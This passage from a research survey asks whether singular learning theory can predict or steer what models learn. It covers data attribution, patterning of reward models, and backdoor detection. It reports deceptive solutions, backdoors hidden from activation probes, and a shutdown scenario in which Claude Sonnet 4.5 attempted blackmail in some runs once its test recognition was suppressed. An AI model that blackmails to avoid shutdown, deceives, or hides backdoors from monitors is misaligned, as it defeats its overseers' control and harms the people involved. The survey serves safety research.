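If an honest solution and a deceptive one behaved identically in training, they would have the same loss, and the posterior would favor the one with the lower learning coefficient, however much data of the same kind was added. To change that, developers would need examples on which the two behave differently, and a deceptive model might recognize those examples as tests.

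Nobody knows whether a deceptive model or an honest one would be simpler. A deceptive model has to represent an aim of its own, infer that doing well in training serves that aim, and then work out how to do well. An honest model needs only the last step, which suggests it has a lower learning coefficient. But a capable model may need long-range planning anyway, and many different aims would give it a reason to behave well in training.

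If a million different aims gave a million separate deceptive solutions with the same loss and coefficient, the formula would give them together a million times the posterior weight of one. With a million training examples, raising their coefficient by 1 would cancel this advantage. But if the aim could vary continuously without affecting training behavior, each free direction would lower the coefficient by about 1/2. The result therefore depends on how a network represents its aims, not only on how many are possible.

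Fine-tuning experiments also show that the aligned behavior can come first. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026) reports that models fine-tuned on insecure code could learn most of the task before they became broadly misaligned. Stopping at 75–87% of progress on the task still gave aligned models, whereas stopping early in the cheese experiment gave the wrong goal. This may be because the fine-tuned models started out aligned and the new data pushed them away from that. These results mean that developers can't assume longer training is safer.

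*Math for AI safety* describes a toy problem that shows how far the theory is from predicting which solution training selects. An agent learns to collect a coin that is usually at the right-hand end of a level, so it could learn either to move right or to go to the coin. The survey reduces the level to one dimension and places the coin randomly in a small share of episodes. The problem is to predict how often a two-layer network will learn to move right, which is unsolved even for a network with two hidden units.

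The program's researchers make fairly modest claims about their results. Carroll and colleagues say the loss and the LLC are central to some principle of selection that nobody has yet formulated for gradient descent. Elliott and colleagues think their theory captures something fundamental about how reinforcement learning proceeds, but call its exact relation to SGD an open problem. Skalse had expected SLT to help explain transitions like these, so the experiments don't contradict his criticism. His objection applies to predicting whether training will select honesty or deception, because the theory gives no general way to tell which has the lower coefficient. Greenblatt asked for predictions of models' later behavior, and neither experiment predicted when a particular network would change.

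## Can posterior sampling trace a model's behavior to its training data?

The selection rule compares whole solutions, using learning coefficients that are hard to measure in large models. Posterior sampling can also support narrower predictions about single training examples. If a model gives dangerous advice, its developers would like to know which examples are responsible. Researchers call this problem training-data attribution. The direct method is to remove an example, retrain the model and compare the two models. Testing a million examples this way would take a million training runs, so researchers try to estimate each example's effect from the finished model.

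### The classical influence function

Suppose we give example i slightly more weight in the total training loss. This tilts the loss landscape by the gradient of the example's loss ℓᵢ, and the minimum moves to where the landscape's curvature balances the tilt. To first order, the parameters move by −H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ per unit of added weight, where H is the Hessian of the total loss. Let φ(w) be the quantity we care about, such as the loss on a test question. The classical influence function is the resulting rate of change in φ:

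IF(i, φ) = −∇φ · H⁻¹∇ℓᵢ.

If φ is a loss, a negative influence means that the example helps.

H has eigenvalues of zero in flat directions, so it has no inverse. The usual remedy is damping, which adds a constant γ to every eigenvalue. With γ = 1, a direction with a curvature of 0.01 has a weight of 1/1.01 in the inverse instead of 100. The result is finite but depends on γ.

The Hessian is also too large to compute for any big network. A layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs has a million weights, so its part of the Hessian has a trillion entries. EK-FAC, the standard approximation, ignores interactions between layers. It builds each layer's part from two smaller matrices, each with a million entries in this example, and then corrects the eigenvalues. More data doesn't remove the error this introduces. EK-FAC also covers only linear and convolutional layers.

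Even an exact calculation would not necessarily predict the effect of retraining. *Where's the Indirect Evidence?* (2026) notes that in neural networks, influence functions approximate how the trained model responds to giving an example more weight. This response can differ from the effect of training without the example from the start.

### The Bayesian influence function

The Bayesian influence function (BIF) avoids the inverse by applying the response identity to a cloud of sampled parameters:

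BIF(i, φ) = −Cov(ℓᵢ, φ).

If the sampled networks that do well on example i also tend to do well on the test question, giving example i more weight should improve performance on that question.

To compare the two methods, suppose that ten numbers have a mean of 2 and one of them is 7. We estimate the mean w of the distribution they came from, assuming Gaussian noise with variance 1 and a flat prior. The loss on a number x is ½(x − w)², up to a constant, and the best estimate is w = 2. We want to know how much the 7 influences this estimate.

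For the classical answer, φ is w itself, so its gradient is 1. The gradient of the loss on the 7 is −5 at w = 2, and H is 10. The influence is therefore −(1/10)(−5) = 0.5.

In the Bayesian calculation, the posterior is a Gaussian with mean 2 and variance 1/10. If we write w = 2 + u, the loss on the 7 is 12.5 − 5u + ½u². The u² term contributes nothing to the loss's covariance with w, because u and u² are uncorrelated, so the covariance is −5 × 0.1 = −0.5. The BIF is the negative of this covariance, which is again 0.5.

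This number is a rate, so it only approximates the effect of removing the 7. By this approximation, the estimate would fall from 2 to 1.5, but it would actually fall to 1.44, the mean of the other nine numbers.

The two methods differ slightly when φ is curved. If φ is the loss on a new number, 4, the classical influence of the 7 is −1 and the Bayesian influence is −1.005. The extra 0.005 comes from the curvature of the two losses, and such terms shrink as the amount of data grows.

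We can add a flat direction by writing the estimate as a + b, so that only the sum matters. H then has no inverse. With damping γ, the classical influence on a + b is 10/(20 + γ), which is close to 0.5 for small γ but only 0.25 for γ = 20. The BIF, sampled with a pull of strength γ toward the trained parameters, gives exactly the same result. Kreer and colleagues show that this holds approximately in general, because the leading term of their local BIF is the damped classical formula, with the pull as the damping. Sampling avoids computing the Hessian and includes higher-order effects, but we still have to choose γ.

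One can judge this method by whether its scores predict the effects of changing the training data, without accepting the rest of SLT. Statisticians had already used the same covariance under the name "Bayesian infinitesimal jackknife", and it depends on neither the free energy formula nor the claim that geometry reveals algorithms. Kreer and colleagues expect the scores to predict well if ordinary training approximates Bayesian inference, so success would give some support to that assumption too.

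### How the computation works and what it costs

The computation starts several SGLD chains at the trained weights. At each step, it records the altered network's loss on every candidate training example and every test question. After the chains finish, it computes the covariance between each example's recorded losses and each question's. Researchers often use the correlation instead, because examples whose losses vary a lot would otherwise dominate.

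A language model's loss is a sum over tokens, so the same sampling runs can show how each training token influences each token of an answer. EK-FAC would need a separate calculation for every token. Kreer and colleagues applied the sampling method to a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model and found that it links words to their synonyms and to their translations, such as "She" and "elle".

EK-FAC takes a lot of computation to fit its matrices, but little for each score after that. The BIF has no fitting stage, but its computation grows with the number of samples times the number of examples and questions. Kreer and colleagues compared the two on 400 training sequences and 18 questions, using 2,000 samples. For the largest Pythia models they tested, the BIF was about 100 times faster.

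With so few examples, EK-FAC's fixed overhead was large per example. Searching an entire training corpus with 2,000 samples would require running the model over the corpus 2,000 times. Each run takes about a third of the computation of training on the corpus once, so the search would take roughly 670 times as much computation as one pass of training. The BIF is therefore practical only when something else has already narrowed down the candidates.

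### Does it predict retraining?

The usual test of an attribution method is the linear datamodeling score. Researchers train many models on random subsets of the data. For each subset, they add up the influence scores of its examples to predict the model's losses, then check how well the predicted ranking of losses matches the actual one. A score of 1 is a perfect match, and 0 is no better than chance.

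Kreer and colleagues first ran this test on a network with 2 million parameters that classifies small photographs from the CIFAR-10 dataset. They trained 100 networks on random subsets and repeated the experiment five times. The BIF matched EK-FAC to within the margin of error, doing slightly better with fewer training images and slightly worse with more. Both beat TRAK, which compares compressed gradients, and GradSim, which multiplies the two examples' gradients. EK-FAC was about five times faster than the BIF on this small network.

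The scores varied widely between the five repeats, though the different methods' scores rose and fell together. Kreer and colleagues conclude that either the score is unreliable or influence functions don't fully capture the effect of the data. Part of the problem may be the formula in their paper, which ranks the questions within each retrained model, whereas the score was designed to rank the retrained models separately for each question. If the experiments followed that formula, a method could score well by distinguishing hard images from easy ones, without identifying which training images mattered.

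The BIF does worse on language. Kreer and colleagues fine-tuned the 14-million-parameter Pythia model on 100 random halves of a set of Wikipedia text. EK-FAC scored 0.221, GradSim 0.198 and the BIF 0.110. The BIF's score may be too favorable, because it was the best found in a wide search over sampler settings. Kreer and colleagues attribute the gap to the difficulty of sampling and expect better samplers to close it.

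The settings give some support to that explanation. The pull outweighed the data in every direction with a curvature below about 60, and in such directions the leading term of the BIF is nearly the same as GradSim. If most directions were that flat, a perfect sampler should have done about as well as GradSim, and the lower score would mostly reflect sampling noise. But then even perfect sampling at these settings would improve little on GradSim, which is a much simpler method.

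Kreer and colleagues did not test several other attribution methods. ASTRA starts from EK-FAC's result and improves it over hundreds of steps per query, which takes more compute. TrackStar can search all 160 billion tokens of an 8-billion-parameter model's training data, although its index can take up to 87 terabytes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) trains one copy of a model toward a given output and another away from it, then ranks training examples by how much their losses change. Without a direct comparison on the same language model, there is no good reason to prefer the BIF to these methods for ordinary attribution.

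*Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026) distinguishes retraining tests from retrieval tests, in which a method has to find examples already known to support a fact. The two can give different results, since retraining without one of many documents that state a fact may change nothing. *Under the Influence* (2026) adds that earlier evaluations on pretraining data did not check whether the highest-scoring examples had the property of interest. An example may score highly because it shares some other feature with the question.

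### Influence that changes during training

A single score at the end of training can miss an example's role along the way. Lee, Smith and colleagues (2025), in *Influence Dynamics and Stagewise Data Attribution*, use SLT to predict that influence can peak or change sign at a phase transition. Suppose the posterior is split between two solutions, with a share p on the first. The covariance between the losses on examples i and j is then the average covariance within the two solutions, plus

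p(1 − p) · (difference in average loss on i) · (difference in average loss on j).

The factor p(1 − p) is largest when the posterior is evenly split. If the second solution lowers the loss on i by 2 and on j by 1, the extra covariance is 0.5 at an even split, but only about 0.02 when one solution has 99% of the weight. If the second solution lowers one loss and raises the other, the extra covariance is negative, so giving one example more weight raises the loss on the other.

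Lee and colleagues tested this on a small linear network that learns the features of eight living things. It first learns to tell animals from plants, then mammals from birds, and finally one mammal from another. Early on, training on the dog helps the network with the sparrow, since both are animals. Later it hurts, because the network is learning how mammals and birds differ, and the harm peaks during that stage.

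Retraining the network without the dog gave a similar pattern, which is good evidence that the sign change is real. The match with the BIF is less impressive, because Lee and colleagues displayed the sampler settings that agreed best with retraining. They also tried removing examples for only short periods, and report that the effect was largest at the BIF's peak.

These results don't depend much on SLT. Lee and colleagues also derived the changes from the equations for gradient descent in this network, and the damped classical formula shows them too. The argument about two solutions may not apply to the measurements, because a sampler held close to one network would rarely visit both solutions.

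In the Pythia models, the influence of induction tokens on one another began to rise at about step 128, peaked around step 30,000 and then fell. Earlier research had found that the induction circuit followed a similar course. The influence of opening and closing brackets on each other was helpful at first but soon changed sign. Lee and colleagues also report that giving induction patterns more weight just as the circuit began to form sped up its formation much more than doing so earlier.

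For developers, this means the timing of an example can matter as well as its content. This also complicates methods that add up an example's influence across saved checkpoints. If an example lowers a loss by 3 early in training and raises it by 3 later, its total influence is zero even though it mattered at both times.

### Which inputs does the model treat alike?

The same covariance can compare any two inputs, including ones the model never saw in training. Adam, Furman and Hoogland (2025), in *The Loss Kernel*, compute it for every pair in a set of inputs:

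K(z, z′) = Cov(ℓ(z), ℓ(z′)).

A high covariance means that the same changes to the weights tend to raise or lower the loss on both inputs together. If two tasks use entirely separate weights, and the total loss is the sum of one term for each task, the covariance between their losses should be zero.

Adam and colleagues checked this with a two-layer transformer trained on addition and division modulo 97. Covariances between addition and division problems clustered around zero, while those within each task were much larger. A map of the inputs separated the two tasks and put division problems with a dividend of zero in a small group of their own. This was an easy test, because the tasks used different input symbols, which are enough to tell them apart.

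They then compared 10,000 images using a network trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labeled photographs. The resulting map separated animals from objects and placed dogs, birds and insects in their own regions, much as the dictionary hierarchy used for the labels does. This order was absent at the start of training, and the broad divisions appeared before the fine ones. The calculation took three hours on four A100 chips.

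The map shows that the covariances contain information about what the network has learned. But similar images often have similar labels, so the agreement doesn't show that the network processes those images by a shared mechanism. Adam and colleagues say that the kernel reveals correlation rather than causation, and recommend using it to find hypotheses to test by other means.

### Finding bad data, filtering it and auditing models

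The most obvious safety use is finding the training data behind a harmful answer. Kreer and colleagues tried something close to this with the 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model. They took a passage in which an assistant describes its objective as helping people, and looked for the training examples that most influenced it. Neither the BIF nor EK-FAC found examples that made obvious sense, and many of the BIF's top examples simply shared words with the passage. They searched only 400 candidates, which may not have included anything relevant.

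Searching more data would run into sampling noise. With 1,000 independent samples, the estimated correlation between two unrelated losses is typically about 0.03 in magnitude. Among a million unrelated examples, the highest would be around 0.15 by chance. Successive SGLD samples resemble one another, which makes the noise worse. A weak influence from a few poisoned documents could easily be indistinguishable from these chance correlations.

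The BIF needs only the value of φ for each sampled network, an advantage that researchers have hardly used. Gradient methods need a differentiable φ, and *Concept Influence* (2026) includes this requirement in its definition of attribution. With the BIF, φ could in principle be the share of a network's answers that a human or another model judges harmful, although every sampled network would then have to produce answers.

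For filtering to work, removing the relevant examples has to change the model. In *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested this with EK-FAC on four language models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They studied whether the models would decline to answer unanswerable questions. For each model, they selected the 2.5% of fine-tuning examples that should most encourage this behavior and the 2.5% that should most discourage it, then trained again.

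Deleting the selected examples or doubling their weight had weak and inconsistent effects, sometimes in the wrong direction. But when Luo and colleagues kept the questions and rewrote the answers to encourage or discourage declining to answer, the behavior changed as intended, and by much more than when they rewrote randomly chosen examples. They found a similar contrast for refusals of unsafe requests.

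So the scores identified useful places to intervene but failed to predict the effect of the change they are supposed to describe. One possible reason is that a model can learn the same habit from many other examples. The experiment used EK-FAC to choose the examples, but the BIF might fail in the same way because it also estimates the effect of small changes in an example's weight. Kreer and colleagues didn't test whether filtering with the BIF removes a harmful behavior.

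Auditors face a further problem if different attribution methods give different answers. *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods* (2026) warns that someone acting in bad faith could choose the method that supports the claim they want to make. An audit would be more convincing if the auditor chose the method beforehand and confirmed the main findings by retraining the model.

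The strongest safety result so far uses the covariances to check a model's inputs instead of its training data. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (Lyons Keenan, Leckie and Erfani, 2026) starts with a small set of trusted inputs on which a model behaves normally. The method samples networks around the trained one and measures how strongly the loss on a new input correlates with the losses on the trusted inputs. A low correlation suggests the model is handling the new input unusually. The method requires the model's weights but not its training data.

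They tested it on backdoors, in which a hidden trigger makes a model misbehave. On a standard set of seven attacks on image models, the method averaged 0.93 on the benchmark's effectiveness rating, compared with 0.83 for the next best method. On language models, its AUROC was at least 98% for every type of backdoor. It also worked on models trained to hide the backdoor from detectors that read their internal activity. This matters because the simple probes that did so well on the sleeper agents are detectors of this kind.

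Lyons Keenan and colleagues offer an explanation based on flat directions. A backdoor that leaves normal behavior intact has to depend mostly on weights that can change without affecting the model's behavior on trusted inputs. When the sampler varies those weights, the loss on a triggered input changes while the losses on trusted inputs stay about the same.

The method also flags unfamiliar inputs, so it might raise many false alarms about harmless but unusual requests. It might miss deception, too, because a model may use the same knowledge and planning to deceive people as it does for honest work. Its deceptive answers might then correlate well with trusted ones, whereas a backdoor depends on a trigger that the trusted inputs lack.

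## Can the theory change what a model learns?

Training-data attribution estimates how given data affects a model. Researchers can also use the same covariances in reverse, to find data that should produce an effect they want. Wang and Murfet call this patterning and present it as the counterpart of interpretability. In *Jesse Hoogland's Shortform*, Hoogland writes that tools for understanding and steering the effects of data are on the critical path to safety.

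### Solving for the data

Developers first choose measurements that stand for the structures they care about, such as how much the loss rises when one attention head's weights vary. They then estimate the matrix χ of susceptibilities, decide on the change dμ they want in the measurements, and solve for the change dh in the data weights:

dh = χ⁺ · dμ.

Here χ⁺ is the pseudoinverse of χ, and the formula leaves out the constant nβ. When there are more kinds of data than measurements, many changes have the same predicted effect, and the pseudoinverse gives the one with the smallest sum of squares. Finally, they train again on the reweighted data.

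Suppose a network could learn either of two rules that fit its training data equally well, but its developers want it to learn the first. The measurements are the learning coefficients of the two solutions, and there are two kinds of data.

| | 1% more weight on kind A | 1% more weight on kind B |
|---|---|---|
| Coefficient of the first rule | +4 | +1 |
| Coefficient of the second rule | +2 | +3 |

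The posterior would shift toward the first rule if that rule's coefficient fell by 1 and the other's rose by 1. Adding more of kind B alone would not achieve this, because it raises both coefficients. If a and b are the percentage changes in the weights of kinds A and B, the developers need 4a + b = −1 and 2a + 3b = 1. This gives a = −0.4 and b = 0.6, so they should give kind A 0.4% less weight and kind B 0.6% more.

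The answer becomes unstable when the two solutions respond to data in almost the same way. If the second row were 4 and 1.1, the developers would have to give A 5.25% less weight and B 20% more. If the true value of that 1.1 were 1.05, they would need to give A 10.25% less and B 40% more. An error of 0.05 in one response would therefore lead them to make only about half the necessary change. Wang and colleagues note in *Patterning in Practice* that a good estimate of χ does not guarantee a good estimate of its pseudoinverse. A standard correction exists, but they did not use it. The problem could be serious for an honest and a deceptive solution, because the two may need much the same knowledge and so respond to most data alike.

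Developers could change the data once, before training, or keep measuring the network and adjusting the data as it develops. Both patterning papers change the data once, using responses measured around finished networks. This assumes that data affects a structure in the same way while the structure is forming as it does afterward. That may not be true, since an example's influence can change sign during training.

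### Speeding up or preventing a circuit

The first experiment used the 3-million-parameter language model. Baker and colleagues had found a pattern in its susceptibilities that separates the induction circuit from the other heads and is paired with a set of tokens in the data. According to the equation, increasing the weight on those tokens should strengthen the circuit, and reducing it should weaken the circuit. Wang and Murfet multiplied the strongest induction tokens' weight in the loss by 0, 1, 2 or 4, and trained four models at each setting.

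With a weight of 0, almost no induction heads formed. With weights of 2 and 4, they formed sooner and attended more strongly to the right tokens. Ordinary models had one or two induction heads, while models trained with a weight of 4 often had three. Wang and Murfet measured this from the heads' attention, so the result does not depend on the sampler. Removing the induction tokens also changed how the heads responded to word endings, numbers and opening brackets. In the runs the researchers plotted, every reweighted model predicted ordinary text worse than the baseline.

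The experiment confirms that the method can find the right tokens, but it is weak evidence that the method is needed. A network that gets no credit for continuing repeated sequences is unlikely to learn to continue them. Researchers could also have found the tokens by searching for repeated pairs, which is roughly how they define induction patterns. The experiment does not compare the two methods. Measuring the susceptibilities took about 500 times as much computation as training the model.

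In two companion experiments, Wang and Murfet changed the data by hand instead of solving the equation. When they replaced long runs of spaces with single spaces, the "spacing fin" dissolved. When they replaced about half of the closing curly brackets with runs of up to 50, a similar fin grew for brackets. These experiments check the method's basic assumption that changing a pattern in the data changes the corresponding pattern in the susceptibilities.

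### Choosing between two rules for brackets

The second experiment, on the bracket task, is a harder test because a network can fit the training data perfectly either by checking the nesting or by only counting brackets. The strings had up to 40 brackets. The training set had 100,000 correctly nested strings and 100,000 incorrect ones, but none with equal numbers of opening and closing brackets in an invalid order. Testing a network on those excluded strings shows which rule it has learned, since only a network that checks nesting rejects them.

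Wang and Murfet took 30 networks that other researchers had trained and selected the three that did best on the excluded strings and the three that did worst. They then estimated how each of 1,024 training strings would affect the learning coefficient around each selected network. The incorrect strings that most raised the coefficient of the nesting networks, relative to the counting networks, were what they called "almost nested" strings, which were correct except for two extra closing brackets at the end. "Almost equal" strings were at the other extreme. In these, the numbers of opening and closing brackets differed by two, and closing brackets were ahead for much of the string.

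They generated more strings of each kind and replaced ordinary incorrect strings with several copies of each new string. They then trained 100 networks on each dataset, combining ten random seeds with ten orderings of the data.

| Training data | Incorrect strings removed | Strings added | Mean accuracy on excluded strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | none | none | 31.0% |
| More "almost nested" | 36,600 | 2 copies of 18,300 | 0.4% |
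| More "almost equal" | 67,100 | 4 copies of 19,000 | 49.7% |

Both shifts went in the predicted direction. Adding "almost nested" strings made all 100 networks learn to count, while adding "almost equal" strings made more of them check nesting. Both datasets contain many duplicated near misses, so duplication alone can't explain the opposite results. But counting fails on new strings, and the shift toward checking nesting, the better rule, was much weaker even though it involved replacing two thirds of the incorrect strings.

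Wang and Murfet also checked 15 of the original networks to see whether their learning coefficients had changed as planned. As predicted, the "almost nested" data raised the coefficient of the nesting solutions and hardly affected that of the counting solutions. The "almost equal" data was supposed to raise the coefficient of the counting solutions, but it lowered the coefficients of all the networks. It lowered those of the nesting networks most, so the gap between the two groups still moved in the intended direction. They suggest that the prediction failed because the change to the data was too large for a linear approximation.

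Someone who thought carefully about the two rules might have predicted both shifts without any sampling. An "almost nested" string breaks the nesting rule only at its last two brackets, so a network gains little by checking the order before then. In an "almost equal" string, the brackets are out of order for much of the string, so checking the order helps more. But people can reason this way only if they understand the candidate algorithms, and the method would be most useful where they lack that understanding.

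Wang and Murfet emphasize that they steered the networks using only strings on which both rules agree. That would be useful against deception, where developers may have no training examples on which an honest and a deceptive model differ. However, the researchers needed the excluded strings, on which the rules disagree, to sort the networks into nesters and counters before they could measure anything. A developer who already had such examples could often add them to the training data.

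### A reward model that prefers long answers

In September 2026, Wang and colleagues applied patterning to a practical problem with reward models, which tend to prefer long, heavily formatted answers. Language models trained with them learn to exploit this preference. Wang and colleagues trained a 9-billion-parameter reward model, based on Google's Gemma 2, on 74,508 pairs of answers. They then estimated how each pair affected the model's losses on RM-Bench, a benchmark that varies style and content separately.

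In RM-Bench's Easy comparisons, the better answer has the more elaborate style. In Normal comparisons, both answers have the same style, and in Hard ones, the worse answer has the more elaborate style. To make the model rely less on style, the researchers aimed for a higher loss on Easy comparisons and a lower loss on Hard ones. A second version set separate targets for five kinds of prompt, which gave fifteen measurements instead of three. They also tested the models on a second benchmark, RewardBench 2. The table gives accuracies in percent, averaged over five training runs.

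| Training | Easy | Normal | Hard | RM-Bench overall | RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 87.6 | 70.6 | 42.4 | 66.9 | 77.4 |
| Three measurements | 73.6 | 69.1 | 56.6 | 66.4 | 76.0 |
| Fifteen measurements | 82.0 | 71.2 | 52.6 | 68.6 | 73.1 |

On Hard comparisons, the ordinary model did worse than the 50% expected from random choice. The three-measurement version scored 14.2 points higher on Hard comparisons and 14.0 points lower on Easy ones. Scores hardly changed on Normal comparisons, where style can neither help nor hurt. Patterning therefore made the model less susceptible to style without making it a much better judge of content, although the three-measurement target also included a lower Normal loss. The effect varied a lot between subjects. Accuracy on Hard comparisons rose from 30% to 66% for chat but stayed at 29% for code.

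The three-measurement version also had a side effect that matters for safety. Some questions sound dangerous but are harmless, such as how to kill an enemy in a video game, and a reward model should prefer an answer to a refusal. The model's accuracy on the Easy comparisons of this kind fell from 96% to 52%. Wang and colleagues traced much of the drop to 2,112 training pairs in which the preferred response was a long answer and the rejected one was a short refusal. Patterning had given these pairs little weight, mostly because of their length. When they reset the weights to 1 and trained again, accuracy recovered to 83% and the gain on Hard comparisons remained. An advantage of intervening through data is that developers can find the examples behind a side effect and test the explanation.

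Wang and colleagues also tried weighting the pairs only by their difference in length. In a single run, this raised Hard accuracy by 30 points but lowered Easy accuracy by 41 and the RewardBench 2 score by 9, so patterning did more than penalize length. But they tried many combinations of target and strength for patterning, while they only matched the length weights to the scale of the patterning weights. They acknowledge that tuning the length weights might have produced a better trade-off. They also consulted RewardBench 2 when choosing patterning's target and strength, so neither benchmark is a fully independent test.

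Methods that don't use SLT are strong competitors here. SteerRM suppresses formatting features inside a reward model without retraining it. Its developers reported gains of up to 13.2 points on Hard comparisons for other reward models. Better data can achieve much more. One 8-billion-parameter reward model, developed using a collection of 40 million preference pairs, scored 93.5% on Hard comparisons. Such data are expensive, and patterning can be used alongside them.

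Patterning also took a lot of computation, with about 2,000 hours on B200 chips to estimate the responses. At the reported settings, it evaluates every training pair 400 times, which takes roughly 100 times the computation of one training run. With that much computation, a developer could instead try about 100 different data mixtures and keep the best. Reusing the weights on other models would reduce the computation. The weights computed on the 9-billion-parameter model raised Hard accuracy by 16.0 points in a 2-billion-parameter model and by 13.6 points in a 27-billion-parameter model, but by only 2.8 points (standard error 1.6) in Llama 3.1 8B, which has a different architecture.

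The intervention was far too large for the equation to predict its effects accurately, because the requested changes in the losses were about as large as the losses themselves. About 5% of the pairs received negative weights in the three-measurement version, and 18% in the other. The researchers swapped the preferred and rejected answers in these pairs, a step the theory does not prescribe. Wang and colleagues conclude that the linear calculation gives a direction for changing the data, and that only experiments can show whether this direction is still useful for large changes.

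### From long answers to dangerous aims

Wang and colleagues treat style bias as a broader test of alignment, because developers who cannot control something so simple have little reason to expect to control anything more consequential. Passing this test is encouraging, but deception would be harder to target. The reward-model experiment relied on a benchmark that exposes style bias, and a deceptive model might behave well on any benchmark. Developers would therefore have to target something inside the model. Wang and Murfet did this with the induction circuit, but they had the advantage of knowing which heads belonged to it.

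Wang and Murfet's example of a target for honesty is "no component should respond to deception patterns in the data". Taken literally, this target would also prevent a model from recognizing a scam or understanding a novel about a spy. A usable target would have to distinguish knowledge about deception from a tendency to deceive, and nobody has found measurements that do this. Wang and Murfet call their safety applications prospective. As of October 2026, no published patterning experiment seems to have targeted deception, power-seeking or a similar disposition.

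They also propose making bad solutions more complex, so that the posterior favors good ones. For example, a reward model may learn to prefer longer answers because that rule is simpler than judging quality carefully. Developers could look for training examples that raise the shortcut's learning coefficient more than that of the intended solution. But the bracket experiment required finished networks of both kinds. Developers may not have a model that has learned the intended solution, and if they did, they might use that model instead of training another.

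### Filtering, steering and intentional design

The simplest alternative is to filter the training data. Giving the induction tokens no weight was in effect filtering. Wang and Murfet argue that naive filtering may fail because the same pattern appears in many examples, mixed with other patterns that developers want to keep. Patterning can in principle change one measurement while holding others fixed, and the fifteen-measurement target is a modest example. That target nearly eliminated the Easy losses on harmless questions, although it reduced performance on RewardBench 2 more.

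Luo and colleagues found that rewriting answers changed a model's behavior far more reliably than deleting or reweighting them. Patterning may have improved the reward model partly through rewriting too, because a negative weight swaps the preferred and rejected answers, which is closer to rewriting an example than to reweighting it. Training with the negative weights set to zero would show how much of the improvement came from these swaps.

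Other methods act on the network while it trains. *Intentionally designing the future of AI*, an essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, proposes breaking each training update into recognizable features and choosing which of them the model should learn. In its example, a model trains on mathematics written in pirate slang. Ordinary training would teach both the mathematics and the slang, whereas "intentional design" would keep only the mathematics. The essay lists patterning among its inspirations, along with gradient routing, which lets selected data update only selected parts of a network.

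Deleting the slang features from each update fails because the model learns to represent the slang another way. Goodfire therefore looks for methods that do not work against gradient descent. In one experiment, it used a probe that detects hallucinations to reward a model during reinforcement learning, but ran the probe on a frozen copy so that the model could not learn to evade detection by changing its own internal activity. Goodfire reports that this reduced hallucinations and that the probe still worked on the trained model. Patterning also avoids working directly against gradient descent, but does so by changing the training data and leaving the training algorithm unchanged.

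Goodfire also points out that an interpretability tool used to train a model no longer gives an independent check on the result. Patterning carries this risk, because a model patterned until its susceptibilities look safe might still be dangerous in a way that susceptibilities miss. Goodfire suggests using some tools for training and keeping different ones for the final evaluation.

Intentional design can respond to what a model is learning at each step, but it needs features that people can recognize. Goodfire says its current techniques shape relatively simple behaviors. Patterning can use any measurement that varies across the sampled networks, including a benchmark loss whose internal causes nobody understands. Patterning also allows some prediction before training, since researchers used weights computed on one Gemma model to improve a larger one.

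It is less clear how much of this advantage comes from SLT. Other influence methods can estimate how a training example affects a benchmark loss, and researchers could invert those estimates in the same way. Infusion, a 2026 method that Wang and colleagues describe, already uses EK-FAC to calculate small edits to training documents that induce chosen behaviors in retrained models. In the retraining tests on a small language model, EK-FAC predicted the effects of data better than the Bayesian influence function. A fair comparison would repeat the reward-model experiment with EK-FAC in place of the sampled covariances and give both methods the same amount of compute.

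## Compared with mechanistic interpretability

Goodfire's methods come from mechanistic interpretability, the attempt to reverse-engineer the computations inside a trained network. This field is SLT's closest rival in explaining what a model has learned. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai et al., 2025) describes the field's subject as the mechanisms that let networks generalize. Hoogland and Murfet, who want to understand much the same thing, helped write the review. But the two programs measure different things and have so far produced different kinds of results.

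### Activations, weights and data

Most interpretability methods keep a network's weights fixed and study its activations, the numbers it computes between input and output. In circuit tracing, for example, researchers train transcoders, simpler functions that imitate parts of the network using only a few features at a time. They then draw a graph of how the active features affect one another and the output. *J-Space* (2026) recounts that Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* traced multi-step reasoning that Claude 3.5 Haiku did not write out, and planning in its poetry.

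A more recent method, the Jacobian lens, turns an activation into a list of words. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) introduced it to a general audience on July 6, 2026, and *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* gives the details. A transformer keeps a vector h at each position in the text, and every layer adds to it. After the last layer, a fixed matrix U turns the vector into a score for each token the model could produce. Applying U to a vector from an early layer gives mostly nonsense, because early layers represent information differently. The researchers therefore calculate how a small change in h would change the final vectors at the same position and at later ones. They average this over positions and 1,000 prompts:

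J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h.

Multiplying h by J, normalizing the result and applying U gives a score for each word. The highest-scoring words are those that the activation tends to make the model output, now or later. Averaging over many prompts separates this general tendency from the activation's effect in a single prompt.

Susceptibilities are first-order responses too, but to a change in the data. They therefore reflect what a component has learned, whereas a lens reading describes one prompt at one moment. The lens also produces words, while a susceptibility is a number that someone has to interpret. Researchers can compute J once for each layer and reuse it on any prompt, but for susceptibilities they need a separate sampling run for every component of every checkpoint.

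### Interventions on production models

Interpretability researchers usually test a finding by changing a representation and checking whether the behavior changes as they predicted. Anthropic did this with Claude Sonnet 4.5 in a scenario where the model handles a company's email and learns from it that an executive is having an affair and plans to shut the model down that day. Before the model had written anything, its lens readings included "leverage" and "threat", but also "fake" and "fictional". In 71% of runs, it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was a test, and it attempted blackmail in none of 180 runs. The researchers then removed the directions for 28 tokens such as "fake" and "simulation" from its activations. With these removed, the model mentioned a test in 3% of runs and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180.

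The model still refused in 93% of the altered runs, so recognizing the test was only one reason for its good behavior. The researchers also chose the 28 tokens from readings on the same six prompts they used in the experiment. Even so, they found a tendency that ordinary testing had missed. Greenblatt could not find this kind of result in SLT's early experiments.

Steering, a similar method that adds a fixed vector to a model's activations or subtracts one, had already helped in a safety evaluation. Google DeepMind's *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* recounts that when Anthropic tested Sonnet 4.5 before its release, the measured rate of misalignment unexpectedly dropped to 0%. The model had become much better at recognizing tests. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a vector for test recognition, the rate rose to roughly 8%. Google DeepMind adds that the main difficulty with such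 experiments is showing that the intervention worked as intended and did not cause the new behavior as a side effect.

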